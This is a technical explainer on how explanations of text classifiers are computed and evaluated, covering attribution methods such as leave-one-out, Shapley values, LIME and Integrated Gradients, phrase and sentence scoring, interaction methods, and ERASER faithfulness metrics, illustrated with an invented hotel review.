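# The level of detail in explanations of text classifiers, and how wording affects it

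## What counts as an explanation of a text classifier, and how detailed can it be?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text. It may sort email into spam and ordinary mail, reviews into positive and negative, or medical abstracts by the condition they describe. Most current classifiers are neural networks with many millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a given text received its label. An explanation method takes the classifier, the text and the label, and tries to identify what in the text produced the label. The resulting explanation can be a number for every word, a marked passage, a list of words, or a short description such as "complains about service". Explanations of the same decision can differ a good deal, partly because some are more detailed than others.

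### From text to label

Before a classifier processes a text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the pieces that the model handles as single units. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split into parts; "overpriced", for example, may become "over" and "priced". The split depends on the model. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) notes that BERT uses WordPiece, while RoBERTa and GPT-2 use byte-pair encoding. The model then converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and does all further computation on these numbers.

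At the other end the classifier puts out one number per label, called a logit. A function named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a logit of 2.2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", the probability of "negative" is about 0.90. The classifier gives the text the label with the highest probability.

An encoder classifier such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes the whole text at once, so its representation of each token depends on the words on both sides. A small label layer, trained on labelled examples, converts a summary of the text into logits. Most early research on explaining text classifiers used such models.

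A decoder classifier is a generative language model, such as a GPT, Llama or Qwen model, that a user prompts for a label. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The user writes an instruction to answer "positive" or "negative", adds the review, and compares the probabilities of these two words as the next token. If "negative" has 0.63 and "positive" 0.07, with the rest spread over other tokens, dividing by their sum gives "negative" a label probability of 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90. If a label spans several tokens, the user multiplies their probabilities. Some commercial providers do not release token probabilities, so the user can only run the prompt many times and count the answers.

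An explanation method needs one output number to explain, and logits and probabilities can lead to different explanations. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining encoders and decoders, lets the user choose but defaults to logits, because softmax makes each label's probability depend on the logits of all the labels. The probability of "negative" can therefore rise merely because the logit for "positive" has dropped.

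### One review, five explanations

Consider an invented hotel review of 19 words:

> The room was clean and quiet. The staff were not helpful, and we waited an hour to check in.

Suppose that a classifier labels it negative with a probability of 0.90. (This number and the other figures for the review are invented too.)

The most common kind of explanation gives every word an attribution score. Deleting "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.45, so "not" scores 0.45. "Hour" scores 0.06, "helpful" 0.05 and "waited" 0.04. "Clean" scores −0.03, because deleting it raises the probability to 0.93.

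A highlight, also called a rationale, marks the evidence in the text without numbers. One highlight for the review is the phrase "not helpful"; deleting both words lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.70. A coarser highlight marks the whole second sentence. Deleting that sentence leaves only the praise for the room and lowers the probability to 0.03.

A keyword list extracts words from the text and ranks them. For this one prediction, the list might be "not", "hour", "helpful", "waited". A list for the whole class of negative reviews might be "dirty", "rude", "refund", "waited", most of which do not appear in the review. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, built a list by deleting each word wherever it appeared in a set of film-review sentences and averaging the effect on the correct label. For a bidirectional LSTM, a type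 of network that predates BERT, "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful" ranked highest. A simpler recurrent network trained on the same data ranked "masterpiece" tenth, so such a list describes a particular classifier as much as the language of reviews.

A concept summary lists concepts instead of words. For the hotel review, it might list "complains about service" as strong evidence for the label and "praises the room" as weak evidence against it. The word "service" never appears in the text, and many other wordings could express the same complaint. Poché and colleagues describe the usual way to produce such a summary in four steps. The user splits the model in two and records the first part's internal activity on a set of texts, looks for recurring patterns in that activity (for example, with a sparse autoencoder), gives each pattern a readable name, and estimates how much each pattern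 contributes to the output.

Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, includes other forms of explanation. Some score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer passages, which suits tasks such as fact-checking, where the label depends on how a claim matches a piece of evidence. Others are free text, in which a model writes out its reasons in sentences.

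### Three meanings of granularity

People who ask for a more detailed explanation may want any of three things, and the word "granularity" covers them all.

Explanations differ in detail partly by the size of the unit, the piece of text that receives a single score. The library of Poché and colleagues lets users choose tokens, words or sentences. It uses words by default because people find parts of words hard to interpret.

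Another is the number of units shown. A method may score all 19 words of the review and display two. Zafar and colleagues, in a study with human readers, highlighted units from the highest score downwards until a tenth of the tokens had colour. Counting each word as one token, two words of the hotel review would reach that limit. With sentences as units, the top sentence alone covers 13 of the 19 words, so a large unit puts a floor under the amount of text on display. Li and colleagues let the classifier settle the number. They searched for the smallest set of words $D$ whose removal from the text $e$ changes the label $L$:

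$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e$$

In the invented review, the answer is the single word "not", because the probability of "negative" without it is below one half. Trying every combination takes too long on real texts, so they trained a second model to approximate the search, using TripAdvisor hotel reviews averaging 120 words.

The last sense of "level of detail" is the degree of abstraction. A score for "waited" applies to that word at one position in a review. The description "complains about service" groups reviews that may have no words in common. A list of keywords for a class falls in between, since it consists of actual words but describes many reviews.

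An explanation can be fine in one respect and coarse in another:

| Explanation of the hotel review | Size of unit | Number shown | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score for every word | Word | 19 | Low |
| A highlight on "not" alone | Word | 1 | Low |
| A score for each sentence | Sentence | 2 | Low |
| Fifty keywords for the class "negative" | Word | 50 | Medium |
| "Complains about service" | Property of the text | 1 | High |
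| Forty concepts, each with a score | Property of the text | 40 | High |

The highlight on "not" uses a small unit but leaves out almost everything else, including the word that "not" applies to. The sentence scores use large units and cover the entire review. Forty scored concepts may take longer to read than the review, even though every concept is abstract. Saying that one method gives "finer" explanations than another therefore means little until someone specifies whether "finer" refers to unit size, coverage, length or abstraction.

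### Four ways to compute a score

Leave-one-out is the simplest way to score a unit: remove it, run the classifier again and take the difference. For a text $x$ with label $y$, the score of unit $i$ is

$$s_i = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without the unit. Li and colleagues used a close variant, the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label, and found the negative scores useful for tracing errors. In the sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", whose correct label was negative, their model did better without the word "revelatory". The method is cheap (20 runs for the hotel review), but it tests each unit only against the complete remainder of the text. "Helpful" scores just 0.05, because "the staff were not" and the hour's wait still yield a negative label. "Removing" also has several meanings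 in practice. Some researchers delete the word, others mask it, and Zafar and colleagues replaced it with the token that stands for an unknown word.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, tests a unit against every possible remainder. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units and $v(S)$ the classifier's output when only the units in $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

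The term in brackets is what unit $i$ adds to the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the units are added in random order (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The score is therefore the average of what $i$ adds over all orders.

If only "not" and "helpful" are treated as units and the rest of the hotel review stays fixed, the output is 0.70 with neither word, 0.85 with "not" alone, 0.45 with "helpful" alone and 0.90 with both. "Not" raises the output by 0.15 if it is added first and by 0.45 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. "Helpful" lowers the output by 0.25 if it is added first and raises it by 0.05 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −0.10. Leave-one-out gave "helpful" a small positive score, so the two methods give the word opposite signs. The Shapley values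 add up to 0.20, which is the difference between the output with both words and the output with neither.

For any text, the scores sum to the output for the full text minus the output for a reference input, and *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the empty string as a typical reference for sentiment classification. Calculating the scores exactly takes a lot of computation. The 19 words of the review have 524,288 subsets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 units. Lundberg and Lee introduced the software package SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It estimates the scores from a much smaller sample of subsets.

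*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the classifier with a simple model that holds only for texts close to the one being explained. LIME makes many copies of the text, removes random words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then selects at most $K$ words and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which of these words are present. The coefficients are the words' scores. Each word gets one score however often it appears, so the two occurrences of "the" in the hotel review count as one. Because the linear model gives each word a fixed contribution, it cannot represent "not helpful" as a combination. Lundberg and Lee proved that this type of regression returns Shapley values if the copies are weighted in a particular way, and that LIME's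 own weights do not produce them.

Gradient scores need no deletions. The gradient measures how quickly the output $f$ would change if a token's embedding $x_i$ shifted slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for all tokens. An embedding has many coordinates $d$, so the method has to reduce them to one number. "Gradient times input" does it this way:

$$s_i = \sum_d x_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,d}}$$

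The weakness, as Sarpong and Commey point out, is that a unit can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero. This happens when the output is already so close to its maximum that small shifts no longer move it. Integrated Gradients, a common remedy, follows a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the real one and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$s_i = \sum_d (x_{i,d}-x'_{i,d})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{i,d}}\,d\alpha$$

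Like Shapley values, these scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the reference.

The choice of reference can change the result as much as the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey take a function that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each input when the reference is (0, 0), but 0 to the first and 1 to the second when the reference is (1, 0). Both results are correct because each explains the difference from a different reference. Their survey also cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods over four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Anyone who publishes attribution scores should therefore name the method, the output and the reference.

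### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against choosing between conflicting explanations by which one makes more sense. They distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A highlight on "not helpful" is plausible for the hotel review, because most readers would give the same reason. But if the training data came from a site where guests mentioned checking in almost only when they were angry, the classifier might rely on the words "check in" and ignore what the review says about the staff. The highlight would then be just as plausible but unfaithful.

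Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a more extreme case, in which a system explains a classifier's output by colouring words in the text. It colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the classifier when the colouring looks sensible and distrust it otherwise, and their decisions improve. Yet the coloured words have nothing to do with how the classifier works. This shows that neither a user's approval nor a user's success at a task is evidence of faithfulness, and they conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring it. The usual alternative is to change the text and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model loses information.

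An explanation can also look odd but be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the important words, though none of them has any connection with religion. The training data supported the list, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation exposed a fault in the model, but a reader who required explanations to be plausible would have rejected it.

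Researchers disagree about how much plausibility should matter. Sun treats it as a separate quality worth having, along with usefulness for the reader's task. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) instead calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because it amounts to persuading people whether or not the model is correct. This objection is strongest when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation shows the model's actual reasoning.

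People can misread even accurate scores when they are displayed. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences with randomly coloured words and asked how important a given word had been to the model. The colour gave the answer directly, but the word's length, capital letters and sentiment also affected the ratings, and short words tended to get lower ones. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of length. In the hotel review, the word with the highest leave-one-out score has three letters, so readers might underrate it if it were shown in colour.

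## How is a phrase or a sentence scored when the model reads tokens?

A classifier works on tokens, but readers usually want scores for words, phrases or sentences. One way to get these is to score every token and then combine the scores within each unit by adding them, averaging them or taking the largest. The alternative is direct scoring, which means removing the whole phrase or sentence and measuring the change in the output.

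These procedures can disagree widely. The second sentence of the hotel review has 13 words. Under leave-one-out, "not" scored 0.45, "hour" 0.06, "helpful" 0.05 and "waited" 0.04. If the other nine words score zero, the sentence can receive any of these scores:

| Rule | Score of the second sentence |
|---|---|
| Sum of the word scores | 0.60 |
| Mean of the word scores | 0.05 |
| Largest word score | 0.45 |
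| Direct removal of the sentence | 0.87 |

The sum is lower than the direct score because the sentence contains several complaints, and deleting one has less effect while the others remain. For the phrase "not helpful", the sum is too high. The word scores add up to 0.50, but deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.20.

### What each rule does to long units

Adding token scores favours longer phrases and sentences if the scores cannot be negative. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) includes a baseline that scores a sentence by adding the lengths of its words' gradient vectors. These lengths are never below zero, so every extra word raises the total. Signed scores avoid this because irrelevant words should score near zero, but they allow opposing evidence to cancel. For example, a sentence with strong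 praise and an equally strong complaint can total zero and look irrelevant.

Averaging lowers the score of a long sentence because of its function words. If the guest had written only "The staff were not helpful", and "not" and "helpful" had kept their scores, the mean would be 0.10, twice that of the original sentence, even though the original contains the same complaint and another one.

Scoring a sentence by its highest-scoring word ignores the other words, so a sentence with five moderate clues ranks below one with a single strong clue. Longer sentences still have a small advantage, because they have more chances to contain a high-scoring word.

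The same rules apply when a tokenizer has split a word. Suppose "over" scores 0.05 and "priced" 0.35, while "dirty", a single token, scores 0.30. "Overpriced" gets 0.40 by adding, 0.35 by taking the largest and 0.20 by averaging, so it ranks above "dirty" under the first two rules and below it under averaging. With averaging, the ranking depends partly on how the tokenizer splits rare words. Methods that delete or mask text can avoid the problem by removing both parts together. Gradient methods produce one score per token, so they always need a rule for combining scores.

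Current software leaves much of this to the user. The library by Poché and colleagues offers four perturbation methods and six gradient methods, and lets the user choose the units. Their comparison of attribution libraries lists no such choice for Captum, Ferret, Inseq or SHAP. Two tools can therefore rank words differently even when they run the same method on the same model, if they use different rules to join the parts of words.

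Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, used both procedures to measure how much each sentence of a prompt contributed to each sentence that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models generated. They split the text at line breaks and then into sentences with a standard tool. For gradient methods, they averaged the scores of all pairs of a token in the prompt sentence and a token in the generated sentence, so sentences of 20 and 10 tokens give an average of 200 numbers. For their perturbation method, they replaced a whole prompt sentence with end-of-text tokens and measured the drop in the log-probability of the output, because this was more efficient.

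The mixture makes their results harder to interpret. On a set of multi-step questions, they removed the highest-scoring sentences first and recorded how fast the probability of the original answer fell. Lower values mean better explanations. For Llama 3 8B, standard Integrated Gradients got 0.474 and standard direct removal got 0.341. Some of that gap may come from the averaging rather than the gradients.

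### The phrase "not good"

A two-word example shows where the disagreements come from. Suppose a classifier scores texts for the positive class, and the score can be negative, like a logit. The score is 0 with neither "not" nor "good" present, 0.8 with "good" alone, −0.2 with "not" alone, and −0.6 with both.

| Score | "good" | "not" | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | What does the word do with nothing around it? |
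| Leave-one-out | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | What changes if the word disappears from the phrase? |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | What does the word add, averaged over both orders? |

Removing the phrase as one unit changes the output from −0.6 to 0, so its direct score is −0.6. This is the effect of having the phrase rather than nothing. The interaction measures how far the pair departs from the sum of its parts:

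$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{good}) - v(\text{not}) + v(\varnothing) = -0.6 - 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 = -1.2$$

Every other number in the example follows from the interaction and the scores of the words alone. A leave-one-out score is the score of the word alone plus the whole interaction, which for "good" is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. A Shapley value is the score of the word alone plus half of the interaction, which for "good" is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Adding the two leave-one-out scores therefore counts the interaction twice, and adding the scores of the words alone leaves it out. Adding the two Shapley values counts it once, which gives the direct score of the phrase.

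The sign of the score for "good" depends on the method, as it does for "helpful" in the hotel review. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with "not interesting". Leave-one-out gives "interesting" a negative score because removing it makes the sentence less negative. A reader could easily misread this score to mean that the classifier treats "interesting" as a negative word in general.

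The Shapley values have a different weakness, which is that they don't show whether a classifier handles "not good" as a combination. A classifier in which "good" always adds 0.2 and "not" always subtracts 0.8 would produce the same two values, although it doesn't model negation. Its interaction would be 0 instead of −1.2, so an explanation has to include the interaction as well as the word scores to show the difference.

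### One condition spread over two sentences

In the "not good" example, adding Shapley values gave the right total for the phrase because the phrase was the whole text. When an interaction crosses the boundary between two units, a unit's combined score differs from its direct score.

Take a classifier that detects refund requests. It puts out 1 if the words "money", "back" and "order" are all present, and 0 otherwise. A customer writes:

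> I want my money back. The order never arrived.

If words are the units, the output rises from 0 to 1 when the last of the three words is added. Each of the three is last in a third of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and every other word has 0. Adding these values gives the first sentence 2/3 and the second 1/3. If sentences are the units, the output rises when the second of the two sentences is added. Each sentence is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

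Both sentences are equally necessary, since removing either one makes the classifier's output 0. The first sentence gets extra credit only because its part of the condition takes two words. In general, if a condition needs $k$ words from one sentence and $m$ from another, the summed scores are $k/(k+m)$ and $m/(k+m)$, while direct scoring always gives 1/2 each. If the customer wrote "refund" and the classifier accepted it in place of "money back", the summed scores would also be 1/2 each.

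The other rules do not settle which sentence should rank higher. Taking the largest word score produces a tie. Averaging gives 0.13 to the first sentence and 0.08 to the second, but the order reverses if the customer words the first as "I would really like to have my money back", because the same total of 2/3 is then divided by nine words.

Direct scoring has the weakness that its results depend on where the writer puts the full stops. If the customer joined both statements with "because", the single sentence would get all the credit. Direct scoring also doesn't show which words inside a sentence matter. However, it suits decisions about whole sentences, such as which one to show a reader, and it never tests fragments like "I want my back". It also takes little computation because a text has far fewer sentences than words, which often makes exact Shapley values feasible to compute.

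### Building up from words to clauses

Hierarchical methods score a text at several levels, such as words, phrases and sentences, so a reader can see where the evidence shifts from favoring one label to favoring another. In 2019 most of this work concerned recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and keep a running summary called the hidden state.

Du and colleagues divide a sentence into phrases before scoring it. A tagger labels each word with its part of speech, and they use patterns in these labels to find noun and verb chunks. "The movie doesn't serve up lots of laughs" becomes "the movie", "doesn't serve up" and "lots of laughs". Clauses form another level.

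The scores come from the way the network updates its hidden state $h$. At each word $t$, the network keeps a proportion $\alpha_t$ of the old state and adds new information $\tilde h_t$:

$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the multiplication applies to each coordinate separately. This equation holds exactly for one common type of recurrent network, the GRU, and approximately for the LSTM. A word's score for class $c$ is the information it added, reduced by everything the network forgot afterwards, and multiplied by the label layer's weights $W_c$:

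$$S_t = W_c\bigl(\alpha_T \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_{t+1} \odot \tilde h_t\bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the last word of the text. For a phrase, Du and colleagues apply the same formula to the change in the hidden state from its first word to its last. In one film review that an LSTM labelled negative, "does" counted slightly against the label, while "doesn't serve up" counted strongly for it.

The phrase score equals the sum of its word scores, although Du and colleagues present it as a step beyond them. The information a word adds is the current state minus what the network kept of the previous one, so adding the formula over consecutive words cancels the intermediate states and leaves the phrase formula. The method can still reflect negation because the information a word adds depends on the state before it. For example, "serve" adds something different after "doesn't" than after "does". The method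 therefore assigns the effect of combining words to the later word, and a sum of word scores cannot separate that effect from what the later word would have contributed anyway.

In their main comparison, Du and colleagues collected 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but", deleted the part with the highest score from each, and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. For the LSTM, the mean fall was 0.318 with their method and 0.253 with the best baseline, Integrated Gradients. For the GRU, the figures were closer, at 0.311 and 0.301. They attribute the baselines' smaller falls to summing unfaithful word scores. But their own phrase scores are also sums of word scores, so the experiment compares different word scores and provides no evidence for scoring phrases directly.

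Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in 2018, does not add up word scores. It runs the network once for a chosen phrase and, at every layer, splits each internal value into a part $\beta$ that comes from the phrase alone and a part $\gamma$ that involves the other words. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the procedure starts by assigning the phrase's own embeddings to $\beta$ and all others to $\gamma$. A linear layer transforms the parts separately. Where the network multiplies two values, products involving outside words go to $\gamma$. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ is harder to split, and the method averages two differences:

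$$\beta' = \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\beta+\gamma+\zeta)-\sigma(\gamma+\zeta)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\beta+\zeta)-\sigma(\zeta)\bigr]$$

Here $\zeta$ is a constant term of the layer. Like the Shapley calculation for "not good", the formula averages what $\beta$ adds when $\gamma$ is present and when it is absent. The phrase's score is the value of $\beta$ that reaches the label layer. A 2019 version, agglomerative contextual decomposition, extends the method to other kinds of network and builds the hierarchy by clustering, so it doesn't need a parser to supply the phrases.

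Jin and colleagues object that $\gamma$ appears in the formula for $\beta'$. The supposed contribution of the phrase alone therefore still depends on the rest of the sentence. To measure the surplus from joining two phrases, they argue, one must first know what each is worth independently of the other. Their alternative, Sampling and Occlusion, works as follows:

1. Choose a phrase, such as "very" in "The film is very interesting".
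2. Let a language model replace the neighbouring words with other plausible ones, and repeat this to get a set of variants. Jin and colleagues drew 20 variants with 10 neighbouring words replaced.
3. In each variant, measure how much the classifier's output changes when padding tokens replace the phrase.
4. Average the changes.

Repeating the procedure for larger and larger phrases gives a tree of scores. The interaction between two neighbouring phrases is the score of their combination minus the sum of their separate scores.

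Jin and colleagues tested the method on film-review sentences in which people had rated the sentiment of every phrase. For a BERT classifier, the correlation between the phrase scores and the human ratings was 0.66 with Sampling and Occlusion, 0.60 with a gradient version of SHAP, 0.41 with ordinary removal and 0.31 with contextual decomposition. For an LSTM, the differences were much smaller. Sampling and Occlusion reached 0.56, as did a simple baseline that gave the classifier only the phrase.

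A high correlation with human ratings is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness, since the classifier may not judge phrases as people do. Making scores independent of context also has a drawback. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is global in the sense that it shows the classifier's average behaviour with a phrase. If the classifier treats "not good" unusually in one sentence, averaging over other contexts can hide this.

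### Searching for interactions in long texts

Parse trees restrict the search to neighbouring words. Jin and colleagues found this adequate for film-review sentences, where replacing more distant words soon stopped improving the scores. In longer texts, evidence can combine across paragraphs, but searching all combinations of words quickly becomes impossible. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five.

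*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores but do not show that the two work as a double negative. Masking "never" switches the classifier's score from positive to negative. SPEX searches for such groups by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that these are small.

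It relies on a Fourier transform, which rewrites the outputs for all possible subsets of words as a list of coefficients, one for each set of words $T$. If $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are visible, then

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S)$$

For "not good", the coefficient is 0 for the empty set, −0.1 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and −0.3 for the pair, which is a quarter of the interaction of −1.2. With two words, multiplying the single-word coefficients by −2 gives the Shapley values, 0.2 for "good" and −0.8 for "not". The transform therefore contains both the usual word scores and the information they leave out.

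SPEX estimates the large coefficients without trying every subset. It chooses the masks so that the coefficients fall into a limited number of bins, where they add up. If most coefficients are near zero, many bins contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the masks flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on which words belong to its set. A decoder designed to correct errors in noisy transmissions then recovers the set from the pattern. SPEX handles about 1,000 units, whereas earlier interaction methods were limited to around 20.

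It still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text of 100 units. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number roughly tenfold by using a regularity in the coefficients. When a group of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too. In "not good", for instance, the pair and both single words have nonzero coefficients. Butler and colleagues tested this regularity on 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They took the groups with the largest coefficients, removed one member at a time from each, and found that more than 80% of the remaining groups were also among those with the largest coefficients.

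ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked copies of the text and trains small decision trees to predict the outputs. These trees add conditions one at a time, which suits groups that grow out of smaller groups. The method then computes the coefficients from the trees, which takes little computation, and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the approximation's accuracy.

Butler and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of the variation in the model's outputs that an explanation could reproduce on new random masks. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per unit. The advantage grew with the number of runs because the linear model stopped improving. The random masks hide about half of the units on average, so this measure mostly concerns texts with half their words missing.

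For someone explaining a text classifier, the gains have to justify the extra model runs. Butler and colleagues' largest setting uses $8n\log_2 n$ runs, or nearly 20,000 for a 300-word review, while leave-one-out needs about 300. Their only text-classification test used DistilBERT, a small encoder, on film reviews; they used the Llama models for question answering. Kang and colleagues also used DistilBERT for sentiment, and SPEX found influential words there about as well as methods limited to pairs. Groups larger than pairs made more difference in question answering.

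Interaction methods also require a choice of unit. Both studies used words for film reviews and sentences for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. In the refund example, however, an interaction score can assign the whole value of 1 to the group "money", "back", "order", so the credit doesn't have to be divided between the sentences.

### What single-word scores cannot represent

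Some of the failures of single-word scores follow from mathematics and no better estimate can repair them. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, proved a result of this kind for self-attributing neural networks, which produce a prediction by adding up contributions from parts of the input:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta(x)_i\,h(x_{G_i})$$

Each $G_i$ is a group of features, such as tokens. The function $h$ processes each group separately, and $\theta(x)_i$ is the group's weight. The explanation is faithful by construction because the model adds up these same contributions to make its prediction. If every group contains a single feature, the model is a sum of single-feature scores.

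You and colleagues ask how well such contributions can match a target function $f^*$ when some features are present and others are not. For a set $S$ of inserted features, the insertion error is

$$\Bigl|f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{G_i\subseteq S}\alpha_i\Bigr|$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the contribution of group $i$. The total error adds this up over all possible sets.

Under the definition, one contribution for "good" and another for "not" have to reproduce the values 0.8, −0.2 and −0.6 in the "not good" example. The total error cannot be less than 1.2, the size of the interaction. Adding a third group that contains both words, with a contribution of −1.2, reduces the error to zero.

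For a more general case, the theorem gives a lower bound on the total insertion error of any model built from single-feature contributions. The features form three equal parts, and the target is a polynomial with two terms. One term is 1 if all features in parts one and two are present, and the other is 1 if all features in parts two and three are present. You et al. also calculated the bound with a numerical solver for increasing numbers of features and fitted an exponential curve to the results, so the exponential growth is a computed trend and not part of the theorem.

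For any polynomial with $m$ terms, a suitable choice of at most $m$ groups brings the insertion and deletion errors to zero. The groups have to match the polynomial's terms, though, and grammatical units may not match them. In the refund example, the single group "money", "back", "order" gives zero error. Using the two sentences as the groups gives a total error of at least 1, because neither sentence has any effect without the other.

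Both theorems concern polynomials and models that predict by adding contributions. They do not give the size of the error when LIME or SHAP explains an existing BERT classifier, although any explanation with one number per word has the same difficulty with interactions. They also do not provide a way to find the right groups.

You et al.'s own system learns the groups. One attention module selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the tokens. An unchanged classifier predicts from each group, and another module weights the predictions. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, the original BERT classifier had an error rate of 31.8%. Their system had an error rate of 36.6%, compared with 38.6% for FRESH, an earlier method that predicts from a single selected group. This two-point advantage is within the reported margins of about two points for their system and four for FRESH. A converted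 version of RISE, a method that scores features by random masking, also had an error rate of 36.6% with a single group of tokens.

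## How can one test whether an explanation found the evidence the classifier used?

Most tests of an explanation change the text, because nobody knows in advance which words a trained classifier relies on. If the highlighted words contain the evidence, deleting them should lower the probability of the label, and deleting everything else should not. Fewer tests use texts in which the researcher already knows where the evidence is.

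### Removing the highlight and keeping only the highlight

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, proposed two scores. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlight:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x_{\setminus r})_j$$

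$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls when the highlighted text is removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the highlighted text is kept, so a low value is good. A negative sufficiency means that the probability rose without the rest of the text.

For the hotel review, suppose that the probability of "negative" is 0.60 for the word "not" alone, 0.80 for "not helpful", 0.95 for the second sentence and 0.50 for an empty text. With the figures given earlier for deletions, the scores are:

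| Highlight | Words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| "not helpful" | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second sentence | 13 | 0.87 | −0.05 |
| Whole review | 19 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

"Not helpful" has lower comprehensiveness than "not" alone, even though it includes that word. Deleting only "not" leaves "the staff were helpful", which is praise, so the score of 0.45 for "not" includes the effect of new evidence for the other label. Deleting both words removes the complaint without adding praise.

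Many methods produce attribution scores rather than a highlight, and someone has to decide how many of the top tokens to delete. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average length of the human highlights in each dataset. They also averaged over several lengths, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\bigl[m(x)_j - m(x_{\setminus r_k})_j\bigr]$$

Here $B$ is the set of five lengths, $r_k$ contains the tokens up to length $k$, and $k=0$ means no deletion. The abbreviation stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and the same average can be used for sufficiency. On film reviews, with a classifier that fed BERT's output into an LSTM, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that control how much each token draws on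 the others. The random scores are the baseline, because deleting any words tends to lower the probability somewhat.

### Agreement with human highlights

ERASER also measures how well an explanation matches the text that people marked. This tests plausibility, because the annotators mark what they think supports the label, without observing the classifier.

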